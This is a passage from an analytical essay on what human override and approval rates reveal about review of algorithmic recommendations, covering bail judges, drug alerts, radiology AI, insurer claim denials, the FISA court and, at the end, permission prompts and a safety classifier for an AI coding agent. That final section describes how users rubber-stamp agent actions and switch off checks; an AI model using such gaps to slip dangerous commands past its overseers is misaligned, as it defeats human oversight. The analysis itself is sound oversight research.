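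For example, the weaker judges were much less likely than the stronger ones to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither predicted misconduct particularly well. They were also more likely to release people charged with violence against an adult, which did predict misconduct. In a survey, the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the stronger judges gave more to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

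The weaker judges also reacted to cases unrelated to the defendant in front of them. In the four shifts after they heard the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points. The stronger judges' rate hardly changed after such cases. The weaker judges became more likely to detain low-risk defendants, which temporarily increased their harsher overrides. They were not rubber-stamping the recommendations, but these overrides weren't genuine judgments about the defendants either, since the defendants' own risk had not changed.

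Public pressure can lower the override rate. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied judges facing competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, judges were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little throughout. The judges had probably become more worried about voters rather than more trusting of the tool, but the override rate alone would not show the reason.

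These findings give some support to Slobogin's argument in *Presumptive Use of Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2023) that well-validated tools should dictate most pretrial outcomes. He expects them to be more accurate than judges and to reduce detention significantly. The mid-Atlantic results suggest that most judges there would make fewer errors if they followed the tool's ranking. But a binding rule would remove discretion from the judges who do better than the tool, and the Wisconsin trial is a reason to test each tool and its cut-off before making them binding anywhere.

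A court could instead try to restrict only the weaker judges. Judges' performance is fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.64 between results in the first and second halves of a judge's cases after adjusting for statistical noise. However, the estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise to tell reliably who does better than the tool. Experience, political affiliation and a law degree don't help to identify the judges who do. Former police officers were less likely to be in the stronger group, but a court could hardly restrict a judge's powers on that basis alone.

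### Overrides that reflect a different aim

All these comparisons evaluate decisions only by missed court dates and new arrests. That is reasonable in the mid-Atlantic city, where the law forbids bail judges to consider anything else. But suppose a judge there releases a single parent she knows is high-risk, because jail would put the children in foster care. If the parent then misses a hearing, the researchers will count the release against the judge. Angelova and colleagues acknowledge that judges with such aims would fall short of their legal mandate but would not necessarily have misjudged anyone's risk.

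Judges' other aims are unlikely to explain most of the gap between their performance and the tool's. When each type of misconduct is weighted by its cost to society, 91% of judges still do worse than the tool. At least 74% do worse within every group of defendants defined by race, age, education or seriousness of charge. About a third of judges had smaller racial disparities than the tool, but the more accurate judges also tended to be fairer, so there is little sign that less accurate judges were giving up accuracy for fairness. These checks can't rule out sympathy for parents or sick people, because defendants were not grouped by parenthood or health.

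The cost of detention also affects whether a lenient override was a mistake. The paper estimates that using the tool at the judges' existing release rates would prevent about 300 offences a year, saving $2.8 million, or about $9,300 per offence. Releasing everyone would free about 1,950 more people a year, who would gain an estimated $58 million in earnings and government benefits, or about $30,000 each. On these figures, jailing a defendant costs more than three times as much as the average offence it might prevent, so release would be cheaper even if an offence of average cost were certain.

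These averages can't justify releasing everyone. The researchers deliberately used low estimates for the cost of crime, such as counting any offence against a person as an assault, so the calculation is of little use for a defendant who might kill someone. The costs also fall on different people, and a judge may think a victim's injury matters more than a defendant's lost wages. But if the main risk is a missed court date, a judge could agree with the tool's prediction and still be right to override its recommendation, even if the defendant then failed to appear.

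Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, measured a similar trade-off in Kentucky, where a programme automatically released people arrested for low-level offences without bail. The programme cut their total hours in detention by 43%. Missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points, and new arrests rose by 0.7 points, which was not statistically significant. The programme would be a failure if judged only by missed court dates, but might well be a success if the hours in jail were also counted.

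Other aims matter even more in sentencing, where the law lets judges pursue several at once. *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* gives the balance between retribution and mercy as an example. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac studied how Virginia judges used risk scores in felony sentencing. The scores influenced sentences, but the researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell as a result. One reason was that judges were lenient towards young defendants, despite their high risk of reoffending.

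Youth raises a risk score because young people reoffend more often, but courts have long treated it as a reason for mercy because they consider young people less blameworthy. If a judge gives a 19-year-old a short sentence because she thinks he won't reoffend, his later record is evidence about whether she was right. If she accepts that he probably will reoffend but thinks he deserves less punishment, a later arrest doesn't show that she made a mistake. The two decisions would look identical in an override log unless the judge also recorded her own estimate of the risk.

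## Clinicians who override alerts and AI readings

Doctors reject drug-safety warnings even more often than the mid-Atlantic judges rejected recommendations to detain. In some hospitals they dismiss more than nine warnings in ten. They clearly don't approve whatever the computer recommends, but a doctor who dismisses every warning without reading it exercises no more judgment than an officer who approves every target. Doctors are much more likely to accept an answer from software that reads scans, even when the answer is wrong.

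### How a drug alert works

When a doctor orders a drug through a hospital's computer system, software checks the order against the patient's record and a set of rules. If the patient has a recorded allergy to the drug, or already takes another drug that interacts with it, an alert interrupts the order. The doctor can accept the alert by cancelling or changing the order, or override it and go ahead. Many systems require a doctor who overrides an alert to pick a reason from a menu or type one in.

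Some overrides don't express disagreement. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined an alert about treating high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. The alert fired 1,243 times, and doctors overrode it 59.6% of the time and chose "remind me next visit" another 14.6%. But in 88% of the overrides, the doctor's stated reason was a plan to repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. These doctors postponed the decision, and the reason they picked doesn't show whether they came back to it.

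### False alarms and alert fatigue

Override rates have been high for decades. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* lists early studies in which doctors overrode 88%, 95% and 58% of alerts, and recent ones with rates of 91%, 94% and 96%. The rate at the hospital it studied was 92%. In *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018) watched prescribers on three English cardiology wards override 69% of 199 alerts.

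Clinicians override alerts mainly because most alerts don't matter for the patient in question. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes an academic medical centre where a new system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission. Reviewers later classed 92% of them as clinically insignificant, which left about four per admission that deserved attention. A doctor would need eight minutes per admission to find those four at ten seconds per alert, but could dismiss all 48 unread and be right 92% of the time. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it to produce 75% fewer alerts, which doctors were more willing to accept.

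Some false alarms come from outdated records, such as a listed allergy to a drug that the patient has since taken without any reaction. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* explains that repeated false alarms can lead to alert fatigue, in which clinicians override alerts out of habit and miss the ones that could prevent harm.

Other alerts are badly designed. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a suicide-risk alert that fired if depression was on a patient's problem list, even when the patient had come to hospital for something else. The alert also gave nurses no way to act on it. If nurses override nearly all such alerts, the hospital should fix the alert before blaming the nurses.

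A high rate doesn't prove alert fatigue, though, because a careful doctor will also dismiss most alerts if most are irrelevant.

### How reviewers judge an override

Researchers review the patient's chart to judge whether an override was justified. They usually consider whether the alert was relevant to the patient and whether the doctor's response was reasonable. Suppose an alert correctly warns that an antibiotic will strengthen the effect of a blood thinner. Overriding it is probably reasonable if the doctor orders extra blood tests, but probably not if the doctor does nothing else.

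*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* studied 24,849 drug-interaction alerts in primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals between 2009 and 2011. Providers overrode 60% of them. The researchers picked the 62 providers who overrode alerts most often, reviewed eight overrides by each, and judged 68.2% of those 496 overrides appropriate.

As with the judges' lenient overrides, that figure is a sign of skill only if providers did better than chance, which depends on how many of the alerts they accepted were also unnecessary. They may well have done better, because the practices had already screened out many unimportant alerts.

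*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* reviewed both overridden and accepted alerts. The researchers chose 20 drugs whose alerts physicians often overrode, and checked the charts for 200 overridden alerts and 182 that physicians had not overridden. Only 28 of the 382 alerts were clinically relevant. At least 172 of the 200 overrides therefore dismissed an irrelevant alert, which is an override precision of at least 86%. But at least 154 of the 182 alerts that physicians went along with were irrelevant too. Some of those needless acceptances may have cost a patient a useful drug. (The share of irrelevant alerts is probably lower for other drugs, since the researchers expected often-overridden alerts to be less relevant.)

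Whether an override is appropriate also varies by type of alert. According to *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, doctors in two Saudi hospitals overrode 95% of more than 4.4 million alerts and gave no reason for 37.7%. Inpatient orders produced 323 alerts for every 100 drugs. Reviewers assessed 307 alerts and found inappropriate overrides most often among drug allergy alerts, where the possible consequences ranged from hives to anaphylactic shock. Switching off all alerts because of the 95% override rate would therefore remove some of the most useful warnings.

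These studies mostly describe risks rather than injuries. Among the inappropriate overrides in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, 28.5% put patients at risk of a sharp fall in blood pressure, 21.5% of serotonin syndrome (a dangerous excess of serotonin) and 16.5% of heart damage. Most of these patients may come to no harm. Measuring the harm would require following them and comparing them with similar patients whose doctors heeded the alert.

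### Why override rates differ between doctors

In more recent hospital data, the override rate depends heavily on the patients a doctor sees. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts from 2020 to 2024. The alert appeared when a doctor ordered a common type of painkiller for a patient whose genes make the body break it down slowly. Doctors overrode 37% of the alerts overall, but the rate was 4% in emergency medicine, 52% in family and internal medicine, and 57% in rheumatology.

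Doctors overrode 60% of alerts when the patient had already taken this type of painkiller, compared with 4% for other patients. Rheumatologists treat many people with long-term joint pain, so this difference may explain much of the gap between their override rate and that of emergency doctors, who may not have been more inclined to follow alerts. A doctor who considers a patient's past experience with a drug is exercising judgment, but renewing old prescriptions without thinking would produce the same pattern.

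Doctors overrode 30% of alerts for patients who break the drug down very slowly, and 39% for those whose genes slow it less. This difference is a better sign that doctors paid attention, because they were more willing to change the order when the risk was greater. But the difference is modest, and doctors may have responded to the label "poor metabolizer" without considering the rest of the case.

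Override rates also vary between hospitals. Infusion pumps deliver drugs into a vein and can warn a nurse who programs a dose outside the hospital's limits. In *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps*, override rates differed markedly even among hospitals whose staff used the pumps' dose-checking software about equally often. The study suggests that the hospitals had set their limits differently. Very tight limits trigger warnings for many safe doses, so nurses at a hospital with such limits will override more often even if they are just as careful as nurses elsewhere.

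### Mammograms with wrong suggestions

In radiology, AI often proposes an interpretation of an image. The clearest experiment on wrong interpretations is by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), and *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews it in detail. The experimenters asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from a new AI product but actually chosen by the experimenters. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

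Radiologists at every level of experience gave the right category about 80% of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, 24.8% among moderately experienced ones and 45.5% among very experienced ones.

These results also give rough values for the quantities behind an override rate. A radiologist who gave the wrong category after a correct suggestion must have rejected that suggestion. One who gave the right category after a wrong suggestion must have caught the error. With 30% of suggestions wrong, this gives:

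| Experience | Rejected correct suggestions | Corrected wrong suggestions | Override rate (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 20.3% | 19.8% | 20% |
| Moderate | 18.7% | 24.8% | 21% |
| Very experienced | 17.7% | 45.5% | 26% |

The override rates are minimums because some radiologists may have replaced one wrong category with another. On these figures, the most experienced group corrected more than twice as many errors as the least experienced, but its override rate could be only six percentage points higher. Inexperienced radiologists were about as likely to reject a correct suggestion as to correct a wrong one.

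The fall from 80% to 20% overstates how much harm the wrong suggestions did, because the 80% came from readers who had correct suggestions, not from readers working alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* also warns against applying the figures directly to practice, because the system was simulated.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI. The AI sometimes marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel. Inexperienced readers rated these harmless features as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with the false marking. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. So experience seems to protect against some false findings, although 30 readings per group is too few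 to show that experts are immune, and the very experienced mammogram readers clearly were not.

Experts in other specialties can also be misled by AI. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians reading chest X-rays followed incorrect AI advice even when told the system was unreliable. In pathology, an AI assistant improved overall performance but led people to follow its mistakes on hard cases.

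Radiologists can also change their minds for good reasons. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainees explained why they revised mammogram ratings after seeing the AI's output. About as many revisions came from going back to an overlooked finding as from trusting the AI over a first impression. But when trainees became more or less confident without changing the rating, the main reason was trust in the AI. An override log would not record this change in confidence, although a radiologist who has become too sure of a rating may be less likely to ask for a second opinion.

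Another study of trainees, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, counted a trainee's answer as automation bias whenever it matched the AI's deliberately wrong one. As in the chatbot experiments, that count can include trainees who would have made the same mistake without the AI.

### Interruptions and proposed answers

Doctors dismiss most drug alerts and often follow wrong AI readings. Both could happen because they are the quickest way to finish the task, even if doctors are no more sceptical of alerts than of AI readings. By the time an alert appears, the doctor has already chosen a drug, so dismissing the alert lets her finish. When an AI proposes a category for a mammogram, the radiologist can finish by accepting it. A doctor who always took the quickest route would override nearly all alerts and almost no AI readings.

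Changing the effort needed to override an alert can change the override rate. Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015), in *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, studied a Japanese hospital where doctors needed a password to override some alerts. The password makes an override slower but gives the doctor no new information about whether the alert is right.

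The two rates also have different denominators. An alert appears only when the software flags a problem with an order, while an AI that reads every scan also produces many readings that the radiologist would have reached anyway. In the hospital where doctors overrode 92% of interaction alerts, 92,272 orders produced 7,098 alerts. If no order produced more than one alert, doctors overrode the software in only about 7% of orders.

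*Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by radiology societies from several countries, warns about both automation bias and the opposite tendency to reject sound advice from an algorithm.

### 1.2 seconds per claim at Cigna

Health insurers in the United States employ doctors, called medical directors, to decide whether a treatment was medically necessary. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that the insurer Cigna uses a system called PxDx for some claims. Software compares the code for a test or procedure with the patient's diagnosis code. If the two don't match Cigna's list, the claim goes to a medical director for denial.

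According to company records that ProPublica reviewed, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in two months. At the average speed, 300,000 claims would take about 100 hours, and the director's 121,000 would take about 40 hours. A former Cigna doctor said, "We literally click and submit," and added that 50 claims took ten seconds.

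The reports don't include the number of proposed denials the doctors refused to sign, so they give no override rate. The review time is stronger evidence that the doctors weren't exercising judgment than a low override rate would be, because nobody can open and read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds. If that figure is right, the doctors generally added nothing to what the software had, and any errors that only the file could reveal would have gone through.

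In one such case, a doctor ordered a vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, himself a physician, because he had persistent bone pain. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill. On appeal, another Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency, although one could hardly have been documented without a test. An independent reviewer later found the test medically necessary, and Cigna paid. The test had confirmed a deficiency, but ordering it was already reasonable because his doctor knew about the pain.

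Cigna replied that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that it automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, and that it involves no AI or algorithm. Patients have already received the treatment, so a denial affects payment, not care. Doctors can resubmit a claim with a corrected code. In *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that sets out both sides' positions, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It said medical directors reviewed the codes, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial.

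Cigna's defence is strongest if the codes are enough to decide these claims. A simple mismatch may need no clinical judgment, and having a doctor check every file might be very expensive and change few decisions. But in that case the doctor's signature is not evidence of medical judgment, and the patients suing Cigna say it promised them that physicians would make the decisions.

In March 2025, a federal judge in California rejected Cigna's argument that it complied with its health plans because doctors operated the system. He held that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plan's plain language, Courthouse News reported in *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). He allowed claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition to continue but dismissed claims for the denied benefits themselves.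 He did not rule on whether the allegations were true.

The case remains undecided. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs asked the court in October 2026 to let them represent a class of 3 million people. The two sides' *Joint Stipulation* (2026) lists a trial date of 30 November 2027.

### What reversed appeals can show

naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, uses a tool called nH Predict to estimate how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital. The *Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleges that UnitedHealth used the tool to override treating physicians while knowing that it had a 90% error rate, and that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, from HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, explains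 that the 90% is the share of appealed denials that were reversed.

That share covers only the denials that patients appealed. If 0.2% of patients appeal, 10,000 denials lead to 20 appeals, of which 18 succeed. The other 9,980 denials might all have been right or all have been wrong, so based on these figures alone, the error rate for all denials could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%.

Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, perhaps because their doctors encourage them. The reversal rate would then overstate the error rate. How much it overstates it depends on how much likelier a wrongly denied patient is to appeal than a correctly denied one. If appeals always reach the right answer, a 90% reversal rate is consistent with any of these combinations:

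| Share of all denials that were wrong | How much likelier wrongly denied patients were to appeal |
|---|---|
| 10% | 81 times |
| 25% | 27 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 75% | 3 times |
| 90% | equally likely |

Patients often can't tell how strong their case is, so an 81-fold difference seems large, but a ninefold difference is easier to believe when only one patient in 500 appeals. The 90% figure is therefore some evidence of a high error rate, but half the denials could still be correct. The figure could even understate the error rate if the sickest patients have the strongest cases and are too ill to appeal.

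Appeals can also produce the wrong answer, as van Terheyden's first appeal did. An insurer may reverse a denial because the patient's doctor has sent new records, in which case the first reviewer may have decided correctly on the information available. It may also pay a small claim because fighting it would cost more.

Appeals do establish a minimum number of wrong denials when enough people file them. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that insurers offering Medicare Advantage, the private version of the US public insurance for older people, denied 3.2 million requests for approval in 2023. Patients appealed about 12% of the denials and won more than 80% of those appeals. So insurers reversed at least 300,000 denials, or nearly 10% of the total.

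Appeal figures for one kind of claim don't easily apply to others. In 2023, the chair of a congressional committee noted that patients in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five denials of advance approval and won about 80% of the time. ProPublica reported that she wrote that if these figures were "at all illustrative" of Cigna's commercial plans, PxDx was leading patients to pay for care their insurance should cover. Her caution was sensible, because PxDx reviews cheap procedures after treatment. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial.

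UnitedHealth Group disputes that nH Predict decided anything. Its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a tool for planning care. According to the memorandum, care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, can approve coverage but not deny it, and a physician reviews every case that might end in a denial. If this is right, when a denial is reversed on appeal, it shows that a physician's decision didn't stand, but not necessarily that the tool's estimate was wrong.

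But a physician's formal authority doesn't show how freely staff could depart from the estimate. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the tool projected, and staff who missed it risked discipline. If so, stays that closely matched the projections could reflect staff's fear of punishment as easily as their judgment of what patients needed.

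The court has narrowed the case to contract claims, mainly that UnitedHealth broke its promise to have clinical staff and physicians make coverage decisions. In March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over a wide range of documents, according to Becker's report *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask for class status. The case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026).

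## Changes and screening that the final approval rate does not record

UnitedHealth says its care coordinators can approve coverage but not deny it. If so, a count of its physicians' decisions leaves out every case that a coordinator approved. Many organisations divide review among several people in this way, and the rate they quote may cover only the last reviewer. That reviewer may reject almost nothing because others have already removed or corrected the bad recommendations.

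### One list, three reviewers

Suppose a machine nominates 1,000 targets and analysts drop 300 of them. Military lawyers review the other 700 and revise 100, for example by choosing a smaller weapon or an hour when a nearby school is empty. The commander then rejects five.

| Reviewer | Received | Stopped | Revised | Passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts | 1,000 | 300 | 0 | 700 |
| Lawyers | 700 | 0 | 100 | 700 |
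| Commander | 700 | 5 | 0 | 695 |

The commander's rejection rate is 5 in 700, or 0.7%. But people changed or stopped 405 of the 1,000 nominations, or 40.5%, assuming the lawyers had not revised any of the five the commander rejected. Maven's staged approvals could produce a similar gap.

But the 40.5% doesn't prove that the review was good. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 nominations are for the wrong building, and the lawyers' revisions don't correct any of these. If the analysts compare every nomination with a second source, the 300 they drop might include 80 of the 100, so the commander receives 20 wrong targets and approves at least 15. If the analysts instead drop 300 at random because there aren't enough aircraft, they remove only about 30 of the wrong ones, so the commander receives about 70 and approves at least 65. The headquarters would report the same 0.7% and 40.5% in both cases.

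The larger figure also covers the headquarters as a whole, so it doesn't show how many of the 700 files the commander read, if any. The analysts' rejections count as much as the commander's if the aim is to protect people from the machine's errors, but the analysts' work can't replace the commander's own judgment where a rule requires it.

### Returned, learned and rerouted cases

An approver can send a proposal back and then approve the revised version. If the software keeps only the final version, the log shows the approval but not the earlier rejection.

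Rejections also become rarer when a system learns what approvers accept. Suppose a commander rejects every target within 200 metres of a hospital, and developers retrain the system on those decisions until it stops nominating such targets. The commander's rejection rate falls, but the earlier rejections still protect hospitals. But if the commander mostly rejected files with blurred photographs, the retrained system might favour targets with sharp photographs, even if the evidence against them was no stronger. The rejection rate would fall in both cases, so an auditor would have to examine how the nominations had changed.

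Some organisations send doubtful cases to someone else. Suppose our commander must forward 40 of the 700 targets to a higher headquarters because the strikes could kill many civilians, and the headquarters rejects 20 of them. The commander's rate covers only the easier cases, so it leaves out those 20 rejections.

### The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court

The best-documented parallel, which involves no AI, is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. Congress established it in 1978, and US agencies generally need an order from the court to wiretap or search someone in the United States for foreign intelligence. The court works in secret and normally hears only from the government. According to Clarke, in *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?*, its judges denied 11 of the 33,900 requests they received between 1979 and 2012, an approval rate of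 99.97%. Critics took this as proof that the court approved whatever the government wanted.

Walton (2013), then the court's presiding judge, replied in letters to Congress that the approval rate covers only final applications. The government normally submits a proposed application at least seven days before it wants a ruling. A staff lawyer checks it against the law, often phones the government with questions, and writes an analysis for the judge. The staff lawyer then tells the government the judge's preliminary view. The government can add facts, amend the application, ask for a hearing, file it unchanged or drop it.

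From July to September 2013, the court's questions or actions led to substantive changes in 24.4% of the matters submitted, either to the government's information or to the powers the court granted. Typing corrections did not count. Walton acknowledged that deciding whether a change was substantial, and whether the court alone caused it, can be a judgment call. A former chief judge of the court made a similar defence in March 2026, saying that judges frequently push back and require modifications (Swift, 2026, *US judge says FISA court not 'rubber stamp' for US intelligence agencies*).

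In 2025, the court changed or refused 3% of applications by one official count and 39% by another. The Department of Justice (2026) told Congress that the court had approved all 250 final applications that included electronic surveillance, and had modified the orders in eight. The same letter includes the courts' administrative office's count of 257 proposed applications for electronic surveillance or physical searches. The court granted 157 of these as proposed, modified 82, and denied 15 in part and three in full. The two counts cover slightly different applications, but most of the gap comes from changes made before the final filing.

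Even the second count leaves out some of the court's influence. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts counts a modification when, for example, the court shortens the surveillance, changes the description of a target or adds a reporting requirement. It doesn't count cases where the government changed only its own application, perhaps by adding facts to show probable cause. Walton's 24.4% included such changes, so it isn't directly comparable with the 39%.

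The office's figures for 2024 are a better comparison. That year the court decided 307 applications of the same kinds and modified or partly denied 79 of them, or about 26%. The rise to 39% in 2025 could mean that judges had become stricter or that the government's drafts had got worse.

Clarke also attributes the high approval rate to government lawyers, who rarely file requests they expect to lose because doing so wastes time and hurts their reputation. After tens of thousands of requests, they know what the court accepts, and in uncertain cases they can go by the judge's preliminary view. Approval rates are similarly high in other proceedings where judges hear only one side. Between 1968 and 2012, courts approved 99.93% of 50,419 requests for ordinary criminal wiretaps.

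This is a strong argument against using the approval rate to condemn the court, but it doesn't show that the court is doing its job. If the judges were lax and the government knew it, the government would file weaker requests and still win nearly all of them. Clarke accepts that ordinary wiretap hearings may be rubber stamps too, and concludes that people should look at what the court approves rather than how often it approves.

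### The critics' answer

The roughly three quarters of applications that did not change are weak evidence of rubber stamping, because they may have deserved approval. Lin (2015), in *On the FISA Court and "Rubber Stamping"*, anticipates that critics will cite this share, but notes that 76% is still far from 99%.

A better objection is that judges who hear only from the government may be unable to discover errors in its facts. The Justice Department's inspector general (DOJ OIG) reviewed 29 applications that the court had approved between fiscal years 2015 and 2019, and found that the FBI had broken its own procedures for documenting factual claims in all of them. The department later reported 209 errors in these applications to the court and judged four of the errors to be material. If those four were in different applications, about one application in seven contained an error that the department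 considered material. Questions from court staff might not expose such an error if the government answers them from the same faulty file.

The Brennan Center's *What Went Wrong with the FISA Court* adds that nobody can appeal a wrongly granted application, because the government is generally the only party. Chin's *Introducing Independence to the FISC* (2021) proposes appointing a permanent advocate to oppose the government and auditing applications the court has already approved. Such audits could find errors among the approvals, which a count of changes can't reveal.

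Walton's figure is still good evidence that the court's judges and staff don't simply sign what they receive, but it is much weaker evidence that they stop unjustified surveillance. If the government is targeting the wrong person, a judge who halves the length of the order has made a substantive change, but the government will still spy on an innocent person.

### How weak review can produce a high rate

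The Brennan Center's larger complaint is about Section 702 of the surveillance law, which covers foreigners abroad. Under it, the court approves general rules for choosing targets and handling their communications, but isn't told who the targets are. ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, estimates in its *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) that there were 349,823 such targets in 2025, and it counts three Section 702 orders for that year.

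On 20 February 2025, the court refused to approve a new programme of counternarcotics surveillance under Section 702, but it approved one on 9 April. There were so few orders that a single refusal makes the rejection rate at least a quarter, even though the court reviewed no individual targets.

Approving targets in batches can have a similar effect. Suppose the 700 targets arrive as 14 lists of 50, and the commander removes one target from each of five lists. The rejection rate for targets is still 0.7%, although the commander changed 36% of the lists.

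The counternarcotics case also shows why re-submission complicates the count. The refusal worked if the government corrected whatever the court had objected to, but it may only have delayed the programme by seven weeks if the government sent back much the same proposal. Finding out which happened would require comparing the two versions.

Software can easily resubmit a rejected proposal. Suppose a system sends every rejected target to the next officer on duty, and each officer rejects half of the targets at random. Officers will approve about 97% of the targets within five attempts, even though the logged rejection rate of 50% looks like severe scrutiny. Counting the final result and the number of attempts for each target would reveal this.

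Trivial edits can also inflate an override rate. If the commander moves the strike time by five minutes for 200 of the 695 approved targets, the override rate rises to 29%, though the changes may protect nobody. Counting only substantive changes, as the surveillance court does, is a sensible safeguard, although someone still has to decide which changes qualify.

### Permission prompts for AI agents

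Claude Code is a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic. Its AI model edits files and runs commands on the user's computer, and by default it originally required the user's approval before each such action. In August 2026, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default on most of its individual and team plans. In this mode, a program called a classifier sorts actions into safe and dangerous, and blocks those it classifies as dangerous.

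Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic suspects many users were clicking by reflex, which its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". But it also says most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If so, a careful user would approve nearly all of them too.

To find out whether people notice danger, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding tasks and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

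This is much better evidence of careless approval than the 97%. But the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users, and Anthropic was using the results to justify a change to its own product. It also doesn't report how often the classifier blocked safe commands. It cites blocks in about 10% of one customer's sessions as evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow legitimate work. A count of blocks can't show either, for the same reason that a count of overrides can't.

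If ordinary users notice danger about as often as the testers did, very few of their rejections are likely to stop a dangerous command. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous. Of 100,000 prompts, users would reject about 3,000, and only about 14 of those would be dangerous. Most of the other rejections might come from users who wanted the work done differently.

Users rejected 39% of plans, in which Claude sets out what it intends to do, compared with 3% of commands. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely, though plans may also need correcting more often than single commands do. Either way, someone who has corrected a plan has less reason to reject the commands that follow, so the 3% rate understates how much users influence the work. But approving a plan doesn't protect against a dangerous command that the plan doesn't mention.

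Users can also stop prompts from appearing. Nearly half of command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let certain commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. If a user rejects three of 100 prompts, then writes a rule covering 80 of the commands she always approves, the same work will produce only 20 prompts. She will still reject three, so her rejection rate will rise from 3% to 15% even though she reviews far fewer commands.

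### Approvals and interruptions

Some users let the agent work without asking and step in only when they see a problem. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, an earlier Anthropic study, found that experienced users of Claude Code approved actions automatically more often than new users did, but also interrupted more often. According to jc-aiwiki, a personal wiki that summarises the study, users with little experience approved every action automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with at least 750 sessions. The wiki also reports that the interruption rate rose with experience, from 5% to about 9%. The Decoder reported that experienced users "don't intervene much more often", which is fair in absolute terms, though the rate nearly doubled.

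A user who has switched on automatic approval doesn't decide on individual prompts. If a log records every action as approved, she will seem never to disagree, even if she watches closely and stops the agent whenever it goes wrong. But the averages don't show that the same people both approve automatically and interrupt the agent. Some experienced users may approve everything without looking, while others approve by hand and interrupt often. An interruption may also be a new instruction rather than a correction.

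Organisations should count approvals and interruptions separately, and record which actions a person considered before they ran. If a user who used to reject three commands a day now interrupts the agent three times a day instead, a combined count shows no change, even though she now acts after the work has started. That may be fine if the agent is writing a draft she can discard, but if it is deleting a database with no backup, she has to refuse before the command runs.

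## How to measure whether review catches errors

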